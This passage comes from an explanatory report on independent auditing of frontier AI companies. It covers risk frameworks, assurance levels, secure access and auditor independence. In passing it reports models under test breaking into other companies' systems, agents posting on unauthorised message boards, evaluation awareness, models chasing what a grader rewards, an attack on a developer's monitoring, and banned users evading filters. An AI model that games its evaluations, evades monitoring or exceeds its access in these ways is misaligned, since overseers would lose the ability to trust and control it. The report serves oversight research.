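The claim holds only if the developer stops every group after its first attempt. The larger figures are not forecasts, because real attempts are not independent. A good filter may block every variation of the same trick, and attackers may learn from their failures. But the figures show that the risk depends heavily on how quickly the developer detects and bans attackers. The capability test does not measure this, so the auditor has to examine the other parts of the system.

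| Part | Requirement | Evidence to request | Test | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Cover all plausible routes to harm | Attack scenarios, red-team reports | Look for each red-team discovery in the scenarios | Nobody considered theft of the model |
| Analysis and evaluation | Thresholds that keep risk within the tolerance | Benchmark records, expert estimates, risk model | Rerun the benchmark and redo the calculation | The score is right, but the risk model allows one attempt per group |
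| Treatment | Safeguards that work in real use | Filter and account logs | Attack the live service, get banned and return | Banned users can open new accounts within minutes |
| Governance | A risk owner, an independent challenger and an informed board | Risk register, board papers, staff interviews | Trace one warning from an engineer to the board | The warning stopped with the manager responsible for the launch |

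The omission of a theft scenario is serious because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's filters. The governance finding helps explain why the other faults lasted. An engineer knew that banned users were coming back, but the only person who heard about it had a reason to keep the launch on schedule.

An evaluator hired to check the benchmark would have correctly reported no problems, and so would a reviewer who checked only whether the developer had followed its 2 per cent rule. An auditor of the whole system would conclude that the evidence does not support the developer's claim, without having to determine the true risk.

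The developer can use the same arithmetic to work out what to fix. If it could reliably limit each group to five attempts, its safeguards would have to let through no more than about 0.5 per cent of attempts, a quarter of the rate that its rule allows. If it could not achieve that, it would have to accept a less capable model or hold the release. The theft scenario would need its own estimate, and that risk would have to fit within the same 1 per cent.

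### Ratings of published frameworks

SaferAI has turned its framework into 65 weighted criteria, which Stelling and colleagues used to rate the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The SaferAI framework's four parts count equally. A score of 0 per cent means the document does not mention the practice, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two more checked the results. SaferAI published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

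The table gives the scores for the five highest-rated companies and for xAI. The peer ceiling is what a company would score if it adopted, for every criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | Median of all 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
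| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 54% |

The developer in the worked audit was unusually easy to audit because it had written down a numerical risk tolerance and a numerical limit for its safeguards. All 12 real companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and none scored above 10 per cent on setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

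The low scores measure how far each company falls short of SaferAI's own ideal, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not how dangerous its models are. The ratings also cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, but a rater that advises companies it rates has a conflict of interest.

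Other ratings use different evidence and get different results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. SaferAI ignores most of this evidence because it reads only the frameworks. In the institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Semafor reported that Meta, which scored half as much as Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings in October 2024, had since overtaken it. But SaferAI's first ratings also counted other public documents, so the change in method may explain some of Meta's rise.

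A company may also break the promises that earned its score. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Other companies may do more than they say in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well for hiring outside auditors who lack the necessary expertise. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the paper treats as leaders in the field. Those companies may have better practices, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to require them to follow through.

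SaferAI's raters would have liked much of what the developer in the worked audit had written, but they could not have discovered that banned users could return immediately.

### Internal audit

When an outside auditor visits only once a year, someone else needs to keep checking between visits. In many large companies, an internal audit team does this. Its members work for the company but report to the board, so the managers they examine can't easily suppress what they find. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which such a team could audit an AI company. Audits of the model cover its capabilities and refusals, audits of the surrounding systems cover things such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of governance cover who can approve or stop a release.

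Findings about models go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. Internal auditors could recheck the filters and account bans after each release. The outside auditor could then test a sample of their work and spend more time on the decisions that change slowly.

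Internal auditors can also make the outside audit cheaper and more thorough. They know where the records are, and they can follow up on a finding after the outside auditors have left. In the worked audit, they might have reported the returning users months earlier. The outside auditor could then have asked what management did about the report, and the answer to that question often reveals more about a company than the original fault. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company carry out its own compliance review first, so that it can fix the obvious problems.

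However, outside auditors can't simply accept internal audit's conclusions, because the company pays the people who reached them. They need to repeat some of the tests and choose which ones themselves. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. This would help a developer that can't hire enough experts, but a firm that provided those specialists should not also be the outside auditor, because it would be checking its own work.

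Few developers have publicly committed to anything like this. In SaferAI's ratings, seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent. But OpenAI scored 90 per cent on board oversight, because a committee of its board can demand reports and review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. That committee would be well placed to receive an internal auditor's findings.

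### Whether the field is ready

A developer could reasonably object that nobody yet knows how to do much of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of such policies only to 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes current practice and unsolved problems at each step of the process. Campos and colleagues admit that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given standard of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance. An auditor might certify guesswork, or hold developers to detailed controls that the next model makes obsolete.

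The objection is much stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. The peer ceiling in SaferAI's ratings is 75 per cent for governance and 39 per cent for analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest an explanation: banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago how to appoint risk officers and inform boards, and AI companies have not adopted these practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. An auditor can establish who is responsible for a risk, or whether a warning reached the board, without new scientific methods.

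Vague commitments are hard to audit, but an auditor can report them as vague. Homewood and colleagues say that reviewers could state that they cannot determine compliance, and could list the commitments that need more precise wording. A company that says it "may" consult experts, for example, could instead specify when it must. A reviewer might otherwise give the company the benefit of the doubt, since almost any behaviour complies with a sufficiently vague promise. A commitment that the reviewer could not test should therefore count as unverified rather than as a pass.

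The lack of good numbers limits what an auditor can approve more than what it can criticise. In the worked audit, the auditor could find the confusion between attempts and groups without knowing how many groups there are, but even a corrected calculation would depend on a guess at the number of groups. In the developer's original version, changing that number from 20 to 5 lowers the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, and changing it to 200 raises the risk to 7.7 per cent. No auditor could honestly certify that the risk was below 1 per cent. An auditor could say that the risk was within the tolerance if certain estimates were right, and list them. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that every audit finding should include its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. If the developer later offered the model free of charge and many more people began trying to misuse it, the auditor's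 conclusion would lapse until someone redid the calculation.

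## Which parts of a wider audit today's evaluators could do

An auditor checking the invented developer's cyber claim had to rerun a benchmark, attack a live service, correct a calculation and trace a warning from an engineer towards the board. Outside evaluators have demonstrated most of these skills in published work, but none appears to have used all of them at one company. Their record is strongest in testing models and weakest in examining how companies make decisions.

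### What evaluators have shown so far

METR's *Featured Research* lists seven projects with developers between October 2025 and August 2026. In these projects, METR worked on most parts of a full audit, though usually on a small piece of each.

| Part of the audit | Who has shown the skill | Published work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | METR, SecureBio | Reviews of OpenAI's gpt-oss method and Anthropic's risk reports | An open-ended search for risks the developer has not listed |
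| Capability testing | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, UK AISI | Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol; UK AISI's cyber ranges | Harder tasks, longer access, and results that put an upper limit on ability |
| Safeguards | FAR.AI and Gray Swan (refusals and filters); METR and Redwood (monitoring of agents) | METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring; a summary of the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Tests of account bans and other protections in the live service |
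| Information security | Irregular; METR for a small part | Irregular's paper with RAND on protecting model weights | A published attempt to steal a developer's weights or tamper with its training |
| Internal use of models | METR | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*; its study of research speed at Anthropic | Full records of what agents did and how the company used its computing power |
| Incident handling | METR and Redwood | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Access to the company's response, controls and remedies |
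| Governance and safety culture | SaferAI, for published policies only | Ratings of 12 safety frameworks | Board papers, decision records and interviews across the company |

In information security and governance, people outside the AI field have the skills that evaluators lack. Penetration testers routinely break into companies' networks to test them, and accountants routinely read board papers, so an audit mainly needs a developer willing to give them access. Brundage and colleagues want whoever leads the audit to see the penetration testers' findings, because otherwise nobody may notice a weakness that falls between ordinary theft and attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning a model's training data. In capability testing, by contrast, evaluators have plenty of experience, but nobody knows how to put a reliable upper limit on what the best models can do.

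Safety culture is probably the least familiar subject for these evaluators. An auditor would have to find out whether staff feel able to delay a launch, which written records seldom show. METR has some practice at asking people about their work, having surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers in early 2026 about how they use AI tools. But it distrusts people's estimates of how AI affects their own work, and staff may be even less candid about whether they would contradict a manager.

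The table leaves out two subjects that a full audit would include. One is emotional dependence on AI systems and the encouragement of self-harm, which Brundage and colleagues count among the risks to audit. The evaluators in the table mostly work on biology, cyber and loss of control. The other subject is how a company uses its computing hardware. Without knowing this, an auditor cannot rule out that the company trained a model it never mentioned.

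Good work on every row of the table would not guarantee an adequate audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. The auditor may examine the main product while a version customised for one customer has weaker protections. The company may relax a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still carry it out in pieces when other software links the steps. And a company may protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly. Somebody has to look for such problems across all the parts, and none of the specialists in the table has that job.

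### The four AI Assurance Levels

A high AI Assurance Level does not mean that a developer is safe, because an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that the developer's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read the chain of thought and switch off the filters, and also sees a few internal documents and interviews key staff. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. Under some professional standards in other industries, this work would not count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost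 $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-2 (moderate assurance) covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices, takes at least several months, and has an estimated cost of $1 million or more. The auditor gets gray-box access to the main systems, samples of training records, accounts of how the company allocated its computing power, and the records behind the company's decisions. It interviews people in the safety, security, policy and product teams. It also repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Because the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, it can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas it samples, but a company could still hide a whole system outside those areas.

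At AAL-3 (high assurance), everything the company does is in scope unless the parties agree otherwise. A lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring reports changes as they happen, and records of computing power would reveal a large undisclosed training run. The auditor verifies every important claim directly and should catch most concealment. The audit still has to assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent and that the monitoring works, because a company that had corrupted the monitoring equipment could deceive the auditor.

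AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to withstand a company or state that is actively trying to cheat. Several independent teams work continuously, make unannounced inspections and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. Employees can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors take almost nothing on the company's word, and should be able to detect even fairly small secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues took the idea partly from arms control, and think an agreement between the United States and China might need it. They estimate either of the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year.

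In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2 was their near-term goal for the leading companies, and they thought it could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. They thought significant investment might make these possible in early and late 2027 respectively, but marked both dates as uncertain. The main obstacle is showing that nothing is missing. For example, an auditor who sees only what the company provides would not know if someone had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

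### Where the work of 2026 falls

Nobody appears to have officially graded the 2026 projects, so any level assigned to them is a judgement. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports belong at AAL-1, where Brundage and colleagues put the 2025 pilot. METR had more time and information in some of the later reviews, but it still relied on Anthropic's answers for much of what it could not test.

The *Frontier Risk Report* had the scope of an AAL-2 audit, but its evidence was mostly at the AAL-1 level because METR depended on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring. The Hugging Face investigation had a narrow scope, but the investigators estimated for themselves how complete their transcripts were, which is the kind of direct check that AAL-2 requires.

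METR's study of research speed at Anthropic came closest to AAL-2 in access and duration, but it was not really an audit because METR was measuring the pace of progress rather than checking the company against a standard. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may have enough access for an AAL-2 audit, and its continuing presence resembles AAL-3. However, the team does not have the authority to examine everything, and it had published nothing by early December.

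No published project from 2026 seems to meet AAL-2 in full. Brundage and colleagues may still have been right, because they forecast when such an audit would become feasible, not when someone would finish one. By the end of the year, evaluators had used most of the necessary methods, but not together at one company.

### Four routes to a wider remit

A single evaluator could hire the people it lacks. Its staff could then share evidence freely, and one organisation would answer for the result. METR is the obvious example. The $71 million in commitments it announced in August would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price, but with fewer than 50 full-time staff it could not carry out nearly that many. It has also said that it lacks expertise in areas such as biology. And if one evaluator did most of the work, most audits would share its blind spots. The Straits Times reported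 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of organisations controlling oversight.

Alternatively, specialists could stay in their own organisations and work under a lead auditor, who would set the scope, combine the evidence and take responsibility for the conclusion. Scarce experts would then not have to change employers. However, the firms would have to coordinate, and each might assume another had checked something. A lead auditor could also put its name to an audit that a subcontractor had actually done. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. The nearest existing example is the consortium that FAR.AI leads for the European Commission, with SecureBio and SaferAI among its members, though it develops evaluations and does not audit companies.

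Anthropic and OpenAI already use several specialists each. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with multiple evaluators at once in the long term. But neither company appears to have appointed a lead auditor, and their confidentiality rules would make a lead auditor's work difficult. At Anthropic, even METR's other staff cannot see the embedded team's material. Unless the contracts let someone outside the company see all the findings, no outsider will be able to judge the company as a whole, because each evaluator will know only one part of it.

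A large accounting, certification or consulting firm could instead buy a technical team, as Accenture did when it acquired Faculty. Accenture can draw on its roughly 799,000 people for interviews, document reviews and project management. It also plans to work with other AI developers, so it could compare their practices. But a large firm is more likely to have other business with the companies it examines, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Buying a team also does not create new experts, so any time Faculty's testers spend at Anthropic is unavailable to others.

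A public body could also do the work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A public institute can use classified information and does not need developers as customers. But governments struggle to match the industry's salaries, and a new administration can change an agency's purpose. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution holds too much power over AI. They accept that AAL-4 would probably need direct government involvement.

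The lead-auditor arrangement looks the most practical for the next few years, because the necessary skills are already spread across organisations and hiring or training people takes longer than writing contracts. A public body could also lead such an audit without employing every specialist.

### The case for staying narrow

Some evaluators might do more good by keeping their work narrow. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement, METR called the science of evaluations its top priority and said it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at this. It wanted to design tests that governments, developers' own teams or other auditors could use. If METR's testers spent their time checking whether a committee had given a required approval, other auditors would have fewer good tests to use.

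Recent findings from Apollo Research show that the tests themselves still need much improvement. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. A paper Apollo published in July 2026 found that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour could therefore fall without the models becoming better aligned. Giving an auditor complete access to a company's paperwork would not solve this problem.

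METR has nevertheless moved into wider work. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR was interested in whichever kind of evaluation mattered most to the claim that AI systems are safe. At the time that was capability evaluation, but she expected it might later be control or alignment. As models become more capable, a developer can no longer argue that its models are too weak to do harm, and must rely more on its safeguards and monitoring to show that they are safe. METR now says it wants to help provide ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk.

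Both positions are reasonable, because only some of the documents in an audit need an evaluator's attention. METR asked how training had affected Claude's chain of thought, which led Anthropic to correct its risk report. An accountant would probably not have known to ask that, but could check whether the board received a report before a launch. Evaluators could join wider audits for the technical questions and leave most of the rest to others.

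### Accreditation

A customer or regulator that cannot judge an auditor's technical work needs a sign that the auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. Organisations would qualify through their certified staff and quality-control systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let university researchers help during their studies. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors, so strictly meeting it requires someone to run such a scheme.

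Certificates alone would show little about how well an auditor works in practice. An oversight body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and compare the conclusions. It could also withdraw accreditation from auditors whose work was poor. The events of 2026 suggest it should inspect how safely evaluators run their tests, too. Irregular was respected for its technical skills, but one of its test environments was connected to the internet without its knowledge.

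Accreditation could also keep outdated methods in use, because formal standards often take years to change, while models can change greatly in months. Brundage and colleagues would therefore set fixed goals for an audit but leave the methods flexible. That seems right, although the oversight body would then have the difficult task of deciding whether an unfamiliar method is an improvement or a shortcut.

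### Secure access

A wider audit gives more people access to a developer's secrets. Hurel and colleagues examine the security risks in a study published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and supported by Google. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They assess kinds of access against seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods used to build it, tampering, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. They rate a risk as high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

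Even black-box access carries some risk, because an attacker can train a copy of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as medium for such queries and high for reading the model's weights. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could plant harmful behaviour that affects every later user. Their ratings are mostly expert opinion because companies disclose few incidents. In one public example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

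The study recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls. An evaluator might work with the weights inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment from which it cannot copy them. The evaluator would have to pass a security check before receiving access, and its credentials would expire automatically. Contracts would require it to delete data and report breaches. These measures would be relevant to cases such as the theft of METR's API key.

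Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries for signs of misuse, but this could weaken an audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare its models for them. An independent custodian could perhaps keep the query records and release them only after a suspected breach. Software that lets each side keep its material secret during a test may also help, but Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

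The RUSI study focuses on people who steal or misuse a model and mostly leaves aside models that misbehave on their own. Its controls would not have been enough to prevent the worst testing failures of 2026, in which models under test entered other companies' systems. The study also gives little attention to board papers and staff interviews, which a wider audit would need and which carry their own risks for the company and its employees.

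### When a finding should expire

An accurate audit finding can become wrong within a few weeks of publication. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and do extra reviews after a new training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track things that can change daily, such as filters and patterns of use.

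Each finding would list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covered, and the changes that would suspend or downgrade it. The company would tell the auditor about planned changes, but the auditor would also need its own way to detect them. It may be able to detect altered weights by comparing a model's answers over time. Brundage and colleagues point out that little research has examined whether outsiders can reliably detect other changes, such as a new filter or new standing instructions to the model.

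When an audit takes a long time, its findings about a model can go out of date soon after it ends. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model about every 110 days. At that rate, a three-month audit that began on the day of a release would finish only about 20 days before the next one. An audit report therefore needs separate expiry conditions for its findings about models and its findings about governance.

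The company must also be required to report changes. An expiry condition could have reopened the *Frontier Risk Report*'s finding about how well companies would notice and stop misbehaving agents, but only if OpenAI had told METR about the unauthorised message boards.

The field has no agreed rule for which changes are important enough to cancel a finding. If every small update did, the auditor could never keep up and people would learn to ignore the warnings. Tying each finding to its assumptions would help. Suppose the auditor of the invented developer had accepted its cyber claim because the company reliably banned attackers after five attempts. A website redesign would not affect that finding, but a fault that let banned users return would suspend it the same day, even if the model had not changed.

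## Independence, payment and the record of auditors in other industries

An evaluator with the right skills and access may still go easy on a company it depends on. AI auditing is too young to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from industries that have relied on auditors for decades. A few famous failures in those industries show how auditors go wrong and what governments did about it. They can't show how often auditors go wrong, because successful audits don't lead to inquiries.

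### How an auditor loses its independence

In most industries the audited company pays the auditor, and even an honest auditor may be lenient if it wants next year's contract. The pressure is greater if the company also chooses its auditor, because it can replace a strict one with a more accommodating one.

A company that controls access can put pressure even on an auditor it does not pay, by shortening the visit, withholding documents or not inviting the auditor back. An audit firm that also has a larger consulting contract with the company may lose that contract if its audit is strict. Individual auditors who hope to work for the company have a reason to be lenient even if their employer does not.

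An opinion article in Financial Express describes a hypothetical drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators, decides which findings to publish and then calls the trial independent. AI developers often hold several of these powers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

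### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses, and Andersen approved the accounts. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to some of the accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen.

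Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but the firm had already lost its clients.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and moved the job of hiring the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of its board. The partner in charge has to change every five years. A firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top finance staff worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The audited company still pays the auditor.

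Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would not have helped with Enron, which provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion a year. The partner in charge and his Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm did, so an AI auditor should probably apply a limit to each team as well as to the whole firm.

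AI auditors would also struggle to stay below the usual limits on the share of income from a single client. If an auditor's only clients were five developers that paid it equally, each would provide 20 per cent of its income. To bring each below 10 per cent, the auditor would have to earn more than half its income elsewhere, perhaps by testing AI products for ordinary businesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason.

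The closest parallel to Andersen's consulting is Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, which also pays Accenture for evaluations. Nothing suggests that this has affected Accenture's judgement. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Andersen had established accounting rules to apply and a legal right to see the books, while AI evaluators usually have no equivalent of either. Andersen's bad audit was exposed when Enron ran out of money, but an AI developer could have dangerously weak safeguards for years without an accident, so a poor audit might never be discovered.

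### The credit rating agencies before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to assess how safe they were. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes how, when an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that held out would have lost its share of a booming market. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

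Shopping for a result can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model deserves to fail, and each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can get a private opinion from n auditors and publish only the best one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it obtains a pass is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

Suppose each auditor independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a developer. A developer that approaches three auditors then has a 27 per cent chance of being wrongly passed by at least one, and with five auditors the chance is 41 per cent. Lenient auditors would also win more business, so the error rate would probably rise over time. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached would remove much of the advantage of approaching several.

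In 2010 Congress set up an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to examine every registered credit rating agency each year. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it, so issuers continued to choose and pay their agencies.

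Frontier developers do choose their evaluators, but they have few to choose from, and METR, the best known, charges nothing. One case so far also goes against the theory. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in 2026, and later that year Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is limited evidence, because it shows only how one company behaved under heavy public attention. The danger would grow if a law required every developer to be audited and many new firms competed for the work.

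### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. MCAS could also act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

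The US House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the respondents with authority delegated by the FAA, 39 per cent reported perceiving potential undue pressure from managers. A 2020 law gave the FAA more say over who holds this authority, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and set penalties for managers who interfere with these employees' work.

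Boeing's delegated employees are more like a developer's own testers, whose results an outside reviewer or a regulator then accepts, than like METR's team at Anthropic, who have another employer and can publish criticism. Both situations arise because the public body lacks people who understand the technology as well as the company does. The MCAS case is also a strong argument for requiring developers to report changes to a model or its safeguards after an auditor has reviewed them, because officials had assessed a weaker version of the software than the one that flew.

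### Payment and goodwill in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have adopted quite different rules about money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and has tightened its rule on donations. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR would accept gifts from employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from these companies' employees, including those made at an employee's direction. The change makes sense because an employee whose wealth depends on a developer's share price has an interest in what METR finds.

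METR uses the companies' models for free in its general research and engineering as well as in its evaluations. An evaluator needs the model it is testing, and paying for it would only move donors' money to the developer. But free use for unrelated work is closer to a gift, and METR would have to replace it if an offended developer withdrew it. Barnes acknowledged that free access is one of METR's conflicting incentives.

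Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that the company generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, because a working industry has to pay its evaluators. Payment cannot depend on the outcome. Apollo refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. The published rule does not mention sales of other products. This gap matters more now because Apollo became a for-profit company with a separate product business two months after writing the rule.

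| Organisation | Published rule on money | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment from AI companies; no donations from frontier developers' staff | Free use of models; permission for access |
| Apollo Research | Fair market price, never contingent on the result; no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | A few large customers; permission for access |
| SecureBio | Follows the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which requires disclosure of financial dependence | Permission for access |
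| Epoch AI | Publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more | Large donors |

Auditors can also become dependent on donors. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *Funders* that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave it about $22.7 million in October 2026. The conflict is less direct than with a developer, because a donor has no product for Epoch AI to approve. But a donor could still influence which risks an evaluator studies, and the evaluator might have to close if the donor withdrew. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and other donors, with no indispensable funder and no company representatives on the board.

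None of these rules addresses access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people who probed models without the developer's approval risked losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Even METR let its need for good relationships with developers affect its *Frontier Risk Report*. The need for developers' permission now seems to threaten the independence of the best-funded evaluators more than developers' money does.

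### Scholl's objection to a market of auditors

The most developed American proposal for reducing this dependence comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that, according to its letter to a congressional committee, takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. Under its plan, the government sets standards for the outcomes AI systems must achieve and licenses independent verification organisations to check whether systems meet them. Developers that choose to take part receive some protection from legal liability. A verifier that fails to ensure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

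Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, argued that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl calls that fanciful, since the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. His main objection is that a verifier's customers are developers, who want a licence to sell with as little delay and expense as possible. He argues that the verifier will therefore provide the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and price.

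In construction, Scholl says, buyers push for strict verification because nobody wants to own a building that burns down. But an AI company's customers may not demand it, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. A customer might even see light checks as a sign that the company is concentrating on useful features.

He doubts that the threat of losing a licence or a reputation would be enough. The rating agencies also had government certification, but their penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

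Supporters first argue that the public can find out little now. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that people learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom says the plan would combine public accountability with private technical skill. Competition is supposed to reward verifiers that find better ways to measure safety, whereas a single government agency might be slow to find them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concedes that the field is young and is not yet the system of trust that AI needs.

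As Freedman and Hadfield argue, voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a verifier with its own right to inspect a developer. But a verifier does not fully have that right if the developer can choose which verifier to use, or decline to use one at all. Scholl's argument is strongest for catastrophic risks because years could pass before a disaster showed that a verifier had been careless. A government that wants this market to work would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work itself.

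### How an honest audit can mislead

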